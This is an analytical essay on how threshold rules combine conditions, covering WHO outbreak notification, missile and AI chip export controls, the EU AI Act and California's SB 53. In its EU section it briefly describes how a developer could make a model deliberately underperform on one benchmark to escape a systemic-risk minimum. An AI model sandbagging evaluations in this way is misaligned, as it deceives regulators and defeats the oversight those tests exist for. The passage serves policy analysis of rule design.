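Amendments to the Regulations took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that eleven states rejected them and two entered reservations. The amendments did not change the four questions, the two-of-four rule or the list of four diseases. The Annex now names clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, but only as events that states must assess using the four questions. States already had to assess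 events of unknown cause this way, so the new wording mainly makes it harder for a government to justify not starting an assessment.

The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, which has an all-of rule. The event must already be a public health emergency of international concern, which WHO's Director-General declares, and must be caused by a communicable disease. Four further conditions must all hold: wide spread across several states, health systems unable to cope, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid coordinated action. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three. The rule for the highest alarm is thus stricter than the rule for the first warning, which makes sense because mistakenly declaring a pandemic does much more harm than issuing a mistaken warning.

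### How accurately people apply the test

The main study of officials is *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, published in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national offices responsible for notification, and 142 of 193 replied. Each office answered the four questions for every event and decided whether notification was required. Seven international experts did the same, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them agreed on it.

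The experts considered five events notifiable and four not, and they could not agree on the tenth. The median office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events but only two of the four non-notifiable ones. The test's specificity, the share of non-notifiable events correctly classified, was therefore 50%, as was its false-positive rate. On average, offices agreed with the experts on 6.2 of the nine events.

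Agreement among the offices followed the same pattern. For six events, 76% to 91% of them chose notification. For the other four, which the experts would not have notified, the majority was only 54% to 60%.

These error rates are rough because they come from so few events. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real events instead. One investigator applied the two-of-four rule strictly, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. Edelstein and colleagues also mention an unpublished WHO workshop from 2006.

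| Study | Events | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO workshop | 10 | 100% | 55% |
| Haustein and colleagues | 10 invented, 9 with an agreed answer | 80% | 50% |
| Edelstein and colleagues | 175 real | 96% | 38% |

All three found that the test catches nearly all important events but also flags many unimportant ones. In the largest study, the rule flagged 124 events, of which 44 were of international concern, and it missed two. Both published studies describe the false alarms as acceptable as long as there are few notifications. That seems right, since a notification only starts a conversation with WHO, while a missed outbreak can spread around the world.

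The errors came mostly from the first two questions, on seriousness and unusualness. The investigator's answer matched the experts' judgment in hindsight for 96% of events on restrictions and 81% on spread, but for only 58% on unusualness and 50% on seriousness. A yes to both of those last two questions is enough for notification, even without any sign of danger to another country. Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening them if WHO ever needs fewer false alarms. Another option would be to require at least one yes on spread or restrictions, but that could delay warnings about a new disease while nobody yet knows how it spreads.

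### When one answer decides the outcome

Offices agreed when an event's implications were obvious. Nearly everyone accepted that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, and that accidental blast and burn injuries would neither spread abroad nor lead to restrictions. They disagreed about matters of degree:

- Was a moderate rise in dengue cases serious?
- Was an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, a serious threat to public health? This was the event that divided the experts.
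- Was a local outbreak of bacteria resistant to all antibiotics unusual, at a time when resistance was rising everywhere?
- Did an unexplained pneumonia that had killed health workers pose a significant risk of international spread?

Most offices considered the resistant bacteria serious, so the decision depended on whether they also found the bacteria unusual. The experts had no clear majority on that question either.

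A two-of-four rule is particularly exposed to this problem. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers. Changing a single answer can change the outcome in the ten sets with exactly one or two yeses, compared with only five sets under an any-of or all-of rule. The two-of-four rule does not necessarily produce twice as many mistakes, because some sets of answers are more common than others. But an intermediate rule like this is reliable mainly for clear cases, such as an event with three yeses, which stays notifiable if an official gets one of them wrong.

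The error formulas for k-of-n rules also assume that indicators err independently. Here the same office answers all four questions, so an anxious official may lean towards yes on all of them and a reluctant one towards no. These shared errors remove much of the protection that using several indicators should give.

Haustein and colleagues found that 64% of offices broke the two-of-four rule at least once, affecting 15% of all assessments. Across the nine events that needed the questions, offices found at least two criteria met in 71% of assessments but considered only 66% notifiable. Following the rule strictly would have lowered the median specificity from two in four to one in four without significantly improving sensitivity, so by the experts' standard, the officials' own judgement improved the results. The experts always followed the rule, which suggests that the offices were too quick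 to answer yes to individual questions and then partly corrected for it when deciding whether to notify.

Clearer thresholds would reduce such disagreement. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, half of the 133 responding offices wanted figures for how many cases of a disease should count. But nobody can set a figure for a disease that does not exist yet, which is why Haustein and colleagues see the Annex's breadth as a major strength.

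### Wuhan on 31 December 2019

The first report of Covid-19 shows how the test works when little is known. A background document from the Dutch Ministry of Health dates the report of a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause in Wuhan to 31 December 2019. On that information alone, an official could have answered the questions as follows.

| Question | What could support a yes | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
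| Serious? | Wuhan is densely populated, which the Annex lists as a sign of high potential impact | Arguable |
| Unusual or unexpected? | The cause was unknown, which the Annex gives as an example of an unusual event | Yes |
| Risk of spread? | Wuhan has international travel links, but a cluster alone does not show that a disease passes between people | Arguable |
| Risk of restrictions? | SARS had also first appeared as an unexplained pneumonia, and it disrupted travel in 2003 | Probably yes |

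A cautious official would have answered yes to at least two of the questions that day, but a reluctant one could plausibly have answered yes to only one and waited for more information. The automatic entry for SARS did not help, because nobody yet knew what the disease was.

A government that began its assessment on 31 December would have had to finish by 2 January and notify WHO by 3 January. WHO posted its first alert for national offices on 5 January, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2020). This is when WHO warned other governments through this channel, so it does not show whether China met its own deadline.

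By the time of the Dutch document, the virus had infected thousands of people and caused a cluster in Germany. All four answers were clearly yes, but other governments would have learned little from a notification. The combination rule matters most in the first days, when the answers are least certain.

The Annex sensibly counts an unknown cause towards notification, though this produces some false alarms. Fearnley and Li (2013) describe an unknown illness with a high death rate among children in Cambodia that met the criteria and turned out to be hand, foot and mouth disease. Cambodia was still right to report it, since a new disease could have looked the same.

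### The government that answers also bears the cost

Haustein and colleagues tested whether officials could recognise a notifiable event, not whether their governments would report one. The events were fictional, the answers were anonymous, and notifying had no consequences. The researchers warn that respondents may have found an unnecessary notification more acceptable than a missed one. A real government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists, so its interests can conflict with its duty to report. The fourth question makes this conflict worse, because the duty is stronger when other countries are more likely to impose restrictions, which is also when the government has more reason not to report.

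Anema and colleagues asked the offices what worried them about contacting WHO early. Excessive media attention was the most common concern (28%), followed by alarm in their own government (25%) and in WHO (23%), and unnecessary trade or travel restrictions (18%). Another 42% had none of the listed concerns. Before notifying, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the national office seeks sign-off from the health ministry before reporting even a listed disease, though it must still report within 24 hours of confirmation.

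In Packer and colleagues' *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), only 5% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true figure is probably higher, since saying yes meant admitting to a possible breach of international law.

The Regulations therefore draw on sources besides the affected state. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, explain that states must also, as far as practicable, report risks they identify outside their own territory, for example when an infected traveller arrives. WHO also asks governments to verify informal reports. It sent 255 such requests in 2025, and governments answered 61% within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan.

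In the Americas, national authorities were the first source for 59% of the events in the 2020 report and 80% of those in PAHO (2024). Governments may have become more willing to report, or just better at detecting outbreaks. Half of the 118 events in the later report proved to be of international concern. That is a higher rate than the studies suggest, perhaps because officials filter out weak cases before anyone applies the test.

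Outside checks reduce the benefit of hiding an outbreak, because the disease may turn up in another country anyway. A treaty that let governments judge their own AI capability would have the same conflict of interest but weaker checks, since a training run in one country may leave no trace in another.

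## Missile and chip export controls: what happens when two technical limits must both be exceeded

Export controls classify products, and a company can redesign a product to change its class. If a control applies only to products that exceed two limits, the company can avoid it by selling a version that exceeds just one. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the US controls on AI chips both started with this kind of rule. The MTCR is an informal arrangement between states, while the chip controls are national rules that legally bind exporters.

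### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven countries founded the MTCR in 1987, and 35 now take part. They agree on common guidelines and a list of controlled items, which each government applies through its own export laws. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides the list into two categories. For complete rockets and drones, the main tests are these:

| Range | Payload | Class |
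| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 300 km | At least 500 kg | Category I |
| At least 300 km | Less than 500 kg | Category II |
| Less than 300 km | Any | Not listed, except some drones with sprayers |

Under the guidelines, governments should apply a "strong presumption" of denial to Category I exports and approve them only on rare occasions. They have more freedom with Category II.

A missile that falls short only on payload moves down to Category II, while one that falls short on range is not listed as a complete system, although its parts may be. The MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, an older handbook chapter, explains why. A nuclear weapon needs a critical mass of nuclear material, which gives it a substantial minimum weight, so a missile must have both range and lifting power to deliver one. Chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum, so range alone is enough for Category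 II. The all-of rule for Category I therefore follows from what makes a missile dangerous, unlike many of the rules in earlier sections.

### Trading range against payload

A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so its maker can choose which combination of range and payload to advertise. Under the MTCR annex, governments are to take this trade-off into account when they review an export.

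An invented missile shows what the clause does. Its empty body weighs 1,000 kg, it carries 2,000 kg of propellant, and its exhaust leaves at 2,200 metres per second. If one ignores air resistance and the distance covered while the engine burns, its top speed and range are roughly:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch / weight after the propellant is gone)

range = speed² / 9.81

With an 800 kg payload, the missile weighs 3,800 kg at launch and 1,800 kg after burning its propellant. Its speed is then 2,200 × ln(3,800 / 1,800) = 1,644 metres per second, which gives a range of about 275 km. The same calculation for lighter payloads gives longer ranges.

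| Payload | Range | Class on these figures alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 kg | 275 km | Not listed |
| 500 kg | 354 km | Category I |
| 400 kg | 388 km | Category II |

The maker could describe this missile as short-range with a heavy warhead or longer-range with a light warhead, and either description would keep it out of Category I. Under the trade-off clause, the missile's classification depends on the figures in the middle row. Because range falls as payload rises, the two limits amount to a single test of whether the missile can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km.

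China accepted this reading in 1994, after the United States had imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan related to China's M-11 missile. *DF-11*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the M-11 a range of 280 to 300 km and a payload of 500 to 800 kg, so its classification could easily depend on which figures one used. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles with enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range and payload their makers had demonstrated or advertised.

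*US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that US Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the test also covered missiles that could reach the threshold if modified. That could include a missile with room for more propellant. A later MTCR handbook (2017) also mentions changes to the amount of propellant, and warns that a launcher sold for small satellites may be able to carry more than 500 kg over 300 km.

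### Disputes over measurement

The trade-off clause works only if governments measure range the same way, and for years the MTCR did not define range. France and Britain sold the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen, with a payload certified at under 500 kg. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* reports that the sellers calculated its range as 290 km at sea level. The United States calculated more than 400 km at altitude, where thinner air lets a missile fly further, and considered the sale a violation.

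The partners agreed on definitions of range and payload in 2002. For drones and cruise missiles, range is the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. For rockets, it is the distance on the trajectory that carries them furthest. Limits on how an operator may use the missile do not affect the calculated range. Payload includes the warhead and, in many cases, supporting structures and decoys, so a maker cannot lower the stated payload by relabelling parts.

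Missile makers still design exports to stay under the limits. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, from Russia's state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, lists a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Russia's own version has a range of 400 to 500 km and a payload of up to 700 kg, according to CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*.

Under a plain all-of rule, Russia would have needed to lower only one of the two figures. It lowered both, which suggests that the trade-off clause has some effect, since a missile that can carry 480 kg for 450 km could almost certainly carry 500 kg for 300 km. The export missile's launch weight of 3,800 kg is at the lower end of the range CSIS gives for the system as a whole. A government reviewing a sale would therefore want to know what physically keeps the range at 280 km, because a limit set in software would not count.

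### A speed condition for drones

By the late 2010s, US officials thought the joint limit covered too much. Christopher Ford, then the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for non-proliferation, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that many modern drones could carry 500 kg for 300 km without being a plausible way to deliver a nuclear weapon. He also argued that refusing to export them left the market to China and other suppliers outside the regime.

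In 2018 the United States proposed treating drones that flew slower than 800 km per hour as Category II, with an exception for cruise missiles. MTCR decisions need consensus, and after two years of talks some partners still objected. In July 2020 the United States adopted the change as national policy. In effect, its test for presuming that a drone export should be refused became:

300 km AND 500 kg AND 800 km per hour

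Adding a condition to an all-of rule can never add members to a class, and here it removed most large surveillance drones. The MTCR's 2017 handbook says that cruise missiles typically fly at high subsonic speeds, below 900 km per hour, and other drones at 360 to 640 km per hour. The limit of 800 km per hour falls between the two groups, but a slow cruise missile could fly below it, so Ford's paper keeps cruise missiles under the strict policy by name. The maker of a drone that flew at 820 km per hour could presumably slow it enough to avoid the strict policy without losing many customers.

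The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses civil and dual-use exports, applied the change in January 2021. The agency's *UAV Policy FAQs* explain that slower drones stayed in the same export class and still needed a licence. But officials would consider each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

Some close allies had asked the United States not to act alone, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the limits for drones could justify relaxing them later for conventionally armed missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) recounts.

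His worry about further loosening was reasonable. In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to allow more flexibility for some Category I exports, including military missiles, to partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. In September 2025 the State Department went further on drones and began reviewing export requests case by case, much as it does for crewed fighter aircraft. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* says the affected drones are no longer subject to the strong presumption of denial, and calls the change overdue but insufficient.

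The speed condition therefore matters much less for military drones than it did in 2020. The MTCR's own list still has only the two limits.

### AI chips with slower links

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips.
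- Its processing performance was at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The link condition made sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links make a fast chip less useful for training.

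Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing performance unchanged. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, and called the result the H800. Both chips were legal to sell in China without a licence.

Nvidia slowed the links because this hurt customers far less than cutting processing performance would have. To get the H100 below the processing limit, the company would have had to cut the chip's performance by about 70%, from roughly 15,800 to below 4,800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote its software to work around the slower links.

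### The October 2023 rule

A year after the first rule, the Bureau dropped the link condition. It kept the processing measure, now called total processing performance, and added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest class became:

performance of at least 4,800 OR (performance of at least 1,600 AND density of at least 5.92)

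The Bureau also created a lighter class for data-centre chips, which companies could sometimes export after giving the government advance notice. A chip outside the strictest class fell into the lighter one if it met either of these pairs of conditions:

- performance of at least 2,400 AND density of at least 1.6
- performance of at least 1,600 AND density of at least 3.2

The density limit stops a company from escaping the strictest class by splitting a chip. Half an A100 would have a performance of about 2,500, below the 4,800 threshold, but it would also have half the area. Its density would still be about 6, so it would stay in the strictest class. To lower the density, a designer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which is expensive.

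| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, fell just outside the new rule. In the lighter class, it met the density requirement in the first pair of conditions but fell 32 points short on performance. Its performance was high enough for the second pair, which required a higher density than the chip had. When a rule lists several sets of conditions and meeting any one set is sufficient, a product is exempt only if it misses at least one condition in every set.

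Nvidia also restored the fast links, which no longer counted, so the H20's links were as fast as the H100's. Each time, the company reduced only what the current rule measured: link speed in the A800 and H800, and processing power in the H20.

### The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

The H20 also had very fast memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. Memory speed matters more for running finished models than for training them, because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching data than calculating. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Matching any one of these was enough, so slowing only the links or only the memory no longer reliably avoided the licence requirement. In July the government said it would grant licences for the H20.

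A separate January 2025 rule, known as the AI diffusion rule, would have kept the existing chip thresholds but extended the licence requirement to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau opened a route for selling more powerful chips to China. Until then it had presumed that it should refuse such licences. Now it would consider an application case by case if the chip met both of these conditions:

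total processing performance below 21,000 AND memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 qualified, with a performance of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. Its B200 met neither condition, with figures of about 36,000 and 8,000. Exporters also had to meet other requirements, such as independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to US sales.

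This rule gives a chip lenient treatment only if its performance is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500. The strict class is therefore an any-of class, since a chip stays in it if either figure reaches its limit. The 2022 rule also joined its two conditions with "and", but those conditions defined the strict class, so a company could avoid it by lowering just one figure.

| Date | Test | How the measures combine |
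| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licence needed | Processing and link speed together |
| October 2023 | Strictest class | High processing alone, or lower processing and density together |
| April 2025 | Licence needed | Memory speed, link speed or a combination |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China | Processing and memory speed both below their limits |

### The cheapest way out

For any counting rule, we can calculate how much a seller would lose by lowering a chip's specifications enough to avoid control. Suppose a chip exceeds limits on links, memory and processing. Getting below the links limit would cost the seller $5 million in lost sales, the memory limit $20 million and the processing limit $40 million.

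| Rule for being controlled | What the seller must lower | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-of | Links | $5 million |
| Two-of-three | Links and memory | $25 million |
| Any-of | Links, memory and processing | $65 million |

To escape an all-of rule, a seller needs to lower only the indicator that is easiest to reduce, whereas an any-of rule requires it to lower every indicator that exceeds its limit. Adding an indicator to an all-of rule can make escape easier but never harder, and adding one to an any-of rule does the reverse. A composite score also lets a candidate choose the easiest cut, as the Basel banks do each December, but the cut has to be large enough to move the average.

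A limit's strength depends on how much the buyer loses when a product is modified to meet it, which may have little to do with how far the original exceeded it. The H100's link speed was 50% above its limit, but buyers of the slower-linked H800 could make up for much of the loss with better software. An all-of rule is safer when its weakest condition is one a dangerous product must meet. Payload comes close to this for nuclear missiles, since a missile can't deliver a warhead too heavy for it to lift, however well it is designed.

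Another remedy is to follow the trade-off clause and judge a product by what its design can do instead of how the maker sells it. A treaty on AI capability could likewise count the largest training run a state's data centres could support, whatever run the state had declared. A government could then not leave a tier by announcing smaller runs while keeping its computers. But inspectors would have to agree on how to estimate that capacity, and the Black Shaheen dispute suggests they should do so before the first hard case.

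### Harmless products under an any-of rule

Critics of any-of rules usually object that they catch products nobody meant to control. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a processing performance of about 5,300 but no fast links to other chips. The 2022 rule did not control it, but the 2023 rule did, on performance alone. The Bureau had anticipated part of this problem, so it exempted chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres and let more powerful consumer chips qualify for export after advance notice. Nvidia soon sold a slightly slower version in China, with a performance of about 4,700. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, warned in 2023 that overly broad controls could harm the industry without making the country safer.

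The RTX 4090 is not entirely harmless, since people use gaming cards for AI work. Civil drones are a clearer example. US missile controls apply to a civil drone if it can fly at least 300 km, whatever it carries, or if it is a certain kind of drone with a sprayer holding more than 20 litres. The controls therefore cover delivery drones and crop sprayers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) concedes that controls had not kept pace with the commercial drone market. From January 2026 the Bureau let companies export such drones to close partners without an individual licence, as long as the drone could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. The Bureau expected its January changes to save 30 licence applications a year. That is a small burden, though the figure leaves out companies that did not try to export because they would have needed a licence.

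In August 2026 the Bureau also relaxed its separate national-security controls on drones. These had covered drones that could fly for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they could also take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a law firm's summary, reports that the old controls covered most drones on the market. The Bureau dropped the gust condition and raised the flight time to three hours. Dropping the condition alone would have brought more drones under control, but the longer flight time more than offset this. Stricter rules remain for drones with certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because a buyer could otherwise buy a cheap drone and remove the equipment.

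The objection is therefore a good reason to set thresholds carefully and write exemptions, but a weaker reason to require every condition. An all-of rule can also catch harmless products, as Ford complained about the MTCR's joint limit. The maker of a harmless product caught by an any-of rule has a strong incentive to tell the government, whereas a company whose dangerous product escapes an all-of rule has a strong incentive to keep quiet. The United States took a year to close the gap that let the A800 through.

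## Current AI laws: alternative routes in the EU, compute and revenue together in California

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both place special duties on the developers of very large AI models, and both use training compute to identify them. The AI Act classifies models and has more than one route into its strictest class, so a model can enter that class without reaching the compute threshold. SB 53 classifies companies and reserves its heaviest duties for those with both a very large model and high revenue.

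### Two routes into the EU's strictest class

The AI Act sets basic duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks, and adds further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*. The further duties are to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies whose models the rules cover.

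The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it meets "any of the following conditions":

- It has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

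The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of training compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, as companies do under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines make this burden explicit, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

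According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*), the legislators thought that systemic risk comes from particularly high capabilities, and that compute was one of several ways to estimate these when the Act was passed. They therefore wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changed and to be able to designate models that the threshold missed. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of the legislature, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

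The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Seven criteria and no formula

Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists what the Commission must take into account when it designates a model:

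| Point | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| (a) | Number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data |
| (c) | Training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences |
| (e) | Results on benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
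| (f) | Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end users |

The Annex does not weight these criteria or specify how to combine them, and the preamble refers only to an "overall assessment". Point (f) uses the same number of business users as the Digital Markets Act, but reaching that number establishes only that one criterion, not systemic risk.

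Counting how many criteria a model meets would work badly here, because the first three largely measure training scale. For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the guidelines' figure. Under a four-of-seven rule, a very large model would get three points for its size and need only one more, while a small but very widely used model might get only two. An equally weighted composite would give training scale 43% of the total weight.

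Article 51 suggests a better grouping, since it refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact. Points (a) to (e) mostly concern capabilities, and points (f) and (g) concern reach. On this reading, a model could qualify through either group, and the Commission would use its judgement within each.

### A further condition in the definition

The words "any of the following" seem to make high-impact capabilities sufficient. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that they are necessary but not sufficient. They point to Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk separately. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model. Their reading turns the rule into:

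(high-impact capabilities OR a Commission decision) AND a systemic risk as defined

Otherwise, they argue, the Act would classify every leading model as a systemic risk, even one with near-perfect safeguards. Article 52 supports them, because it lets a provider show that a model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. But the provider has to prove this, so the extra condition works more like a possible defence than a test that the Commission must apply to every model. The guidelines may narrow the defence further. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a provider contests its classification by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which a capable but well-guarded model could not do.

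The definition matters even more for widely used models with modest capabilities. If a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, the Commission could hardly designate such a model for its reach alone. Yet Article 51, which is binding, allows designation for an equivalent impact, and the non-binding preamble mentions reach as an alternative to capability. It therefore remains unclear whether reach alone is enough.

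Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and then set separate thresholds for the duties. They note that under the present definition, a model can leave the class because competitors have released better ones, even though its own risks have not changed. Banks' Basel scores have the same weakness.

### A score for capabilities and a count for reach

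In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a composite score that combines four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They tested 33 models and set the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of results that best captures the differences between models. The weights were almost equal, between 23% and 26%. The regulator chooses a reference model, and its score is the cut-off. As an illustration, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

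Their data show why a second route is useful. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above the cut-off, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The compute presumption therefore covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one, though the Commission could still designate the stronger model based on that model's benchmark results.

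To save money on testing, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest minimum results that a model must reach before anyone calculates its overall score, such as 65% on general knowledge, 40% on science and 45% on mathematics. A model that misses any of these is excluded. The minimums would not have changed the result for any of the nine models at or above the cut-off, but they add an all-of rule, which a developer could easily exploit by having its model underperform on one test. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79% on general knowledge and 3.11 overall. If its developer deliberately lowered the knowledge result to 64%, the overall score would still be about 2.7, far above the cut-off, but the model would be excluded for missing the first minimum. Hobbhahn and colleagues do consider deliberate underperformance; they propose a ban on training models on the test questions and expect companies to fear for their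 reputation.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting the people who use a model directly each month, with a threshold probably in the millions. They worry that a biased model with many users could gradually shift public opinion, even if it is far from the most capable. They consider this less severe than the risks from advanced capabilities but almost certainly happening already. Neither group proposes a way to combine the capability score with the number of users.

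### How unpredictable is the Commission's list?

Hacker and colleagues report a concern in earlier scholarship that vague criteria for systemic risk could lead the Commission to designate models unevenly and under political influence. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises Carey's critique that relying on systemic risk makes the law uncertain and leaves private companies to define critical risks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmarks change too quickly to give companies legal certainty and that compute is preferable for now.

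The objection applies mainly to models below 10^25 FLOP, since providers above that threshold know the presumption applies to them. A company with a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, good benchmark results and 20,000 business users cannot work out from the Annex whether the model will be designated. If it is, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

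A fixed formula would be more predictable, but companies would know exactly what to change to stay out, as Nvidia did under the 2022 chip rule. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without giving up its discretion by publishing a few combinations that would normally lead to designation, such as a given benchmark score or number of users. The Act lets it update the Annex for this purpose.

### California's two conditions

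SB 53 became law on LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) date of 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two levels of duty, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A *large frontier developer* also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

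The lighter level therefore has one condition, and the heavier level has an all-of rule with two. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law's definition of such a risk includes a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

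The revenue condition also affects enforcement. An analysis for the California Legislature describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without facing that penalty.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million partly to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the revenue condition as a way to aim the law at the largest AI companies. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to change who counts as a covered developer. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the Legislature will decide. California's thresholds will therefore probably be harder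 to update than the EU's.

### New York's change of condition

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, paired the same compute threshold with a spending condition. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train their largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace the spending condition with California's revenue condition. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

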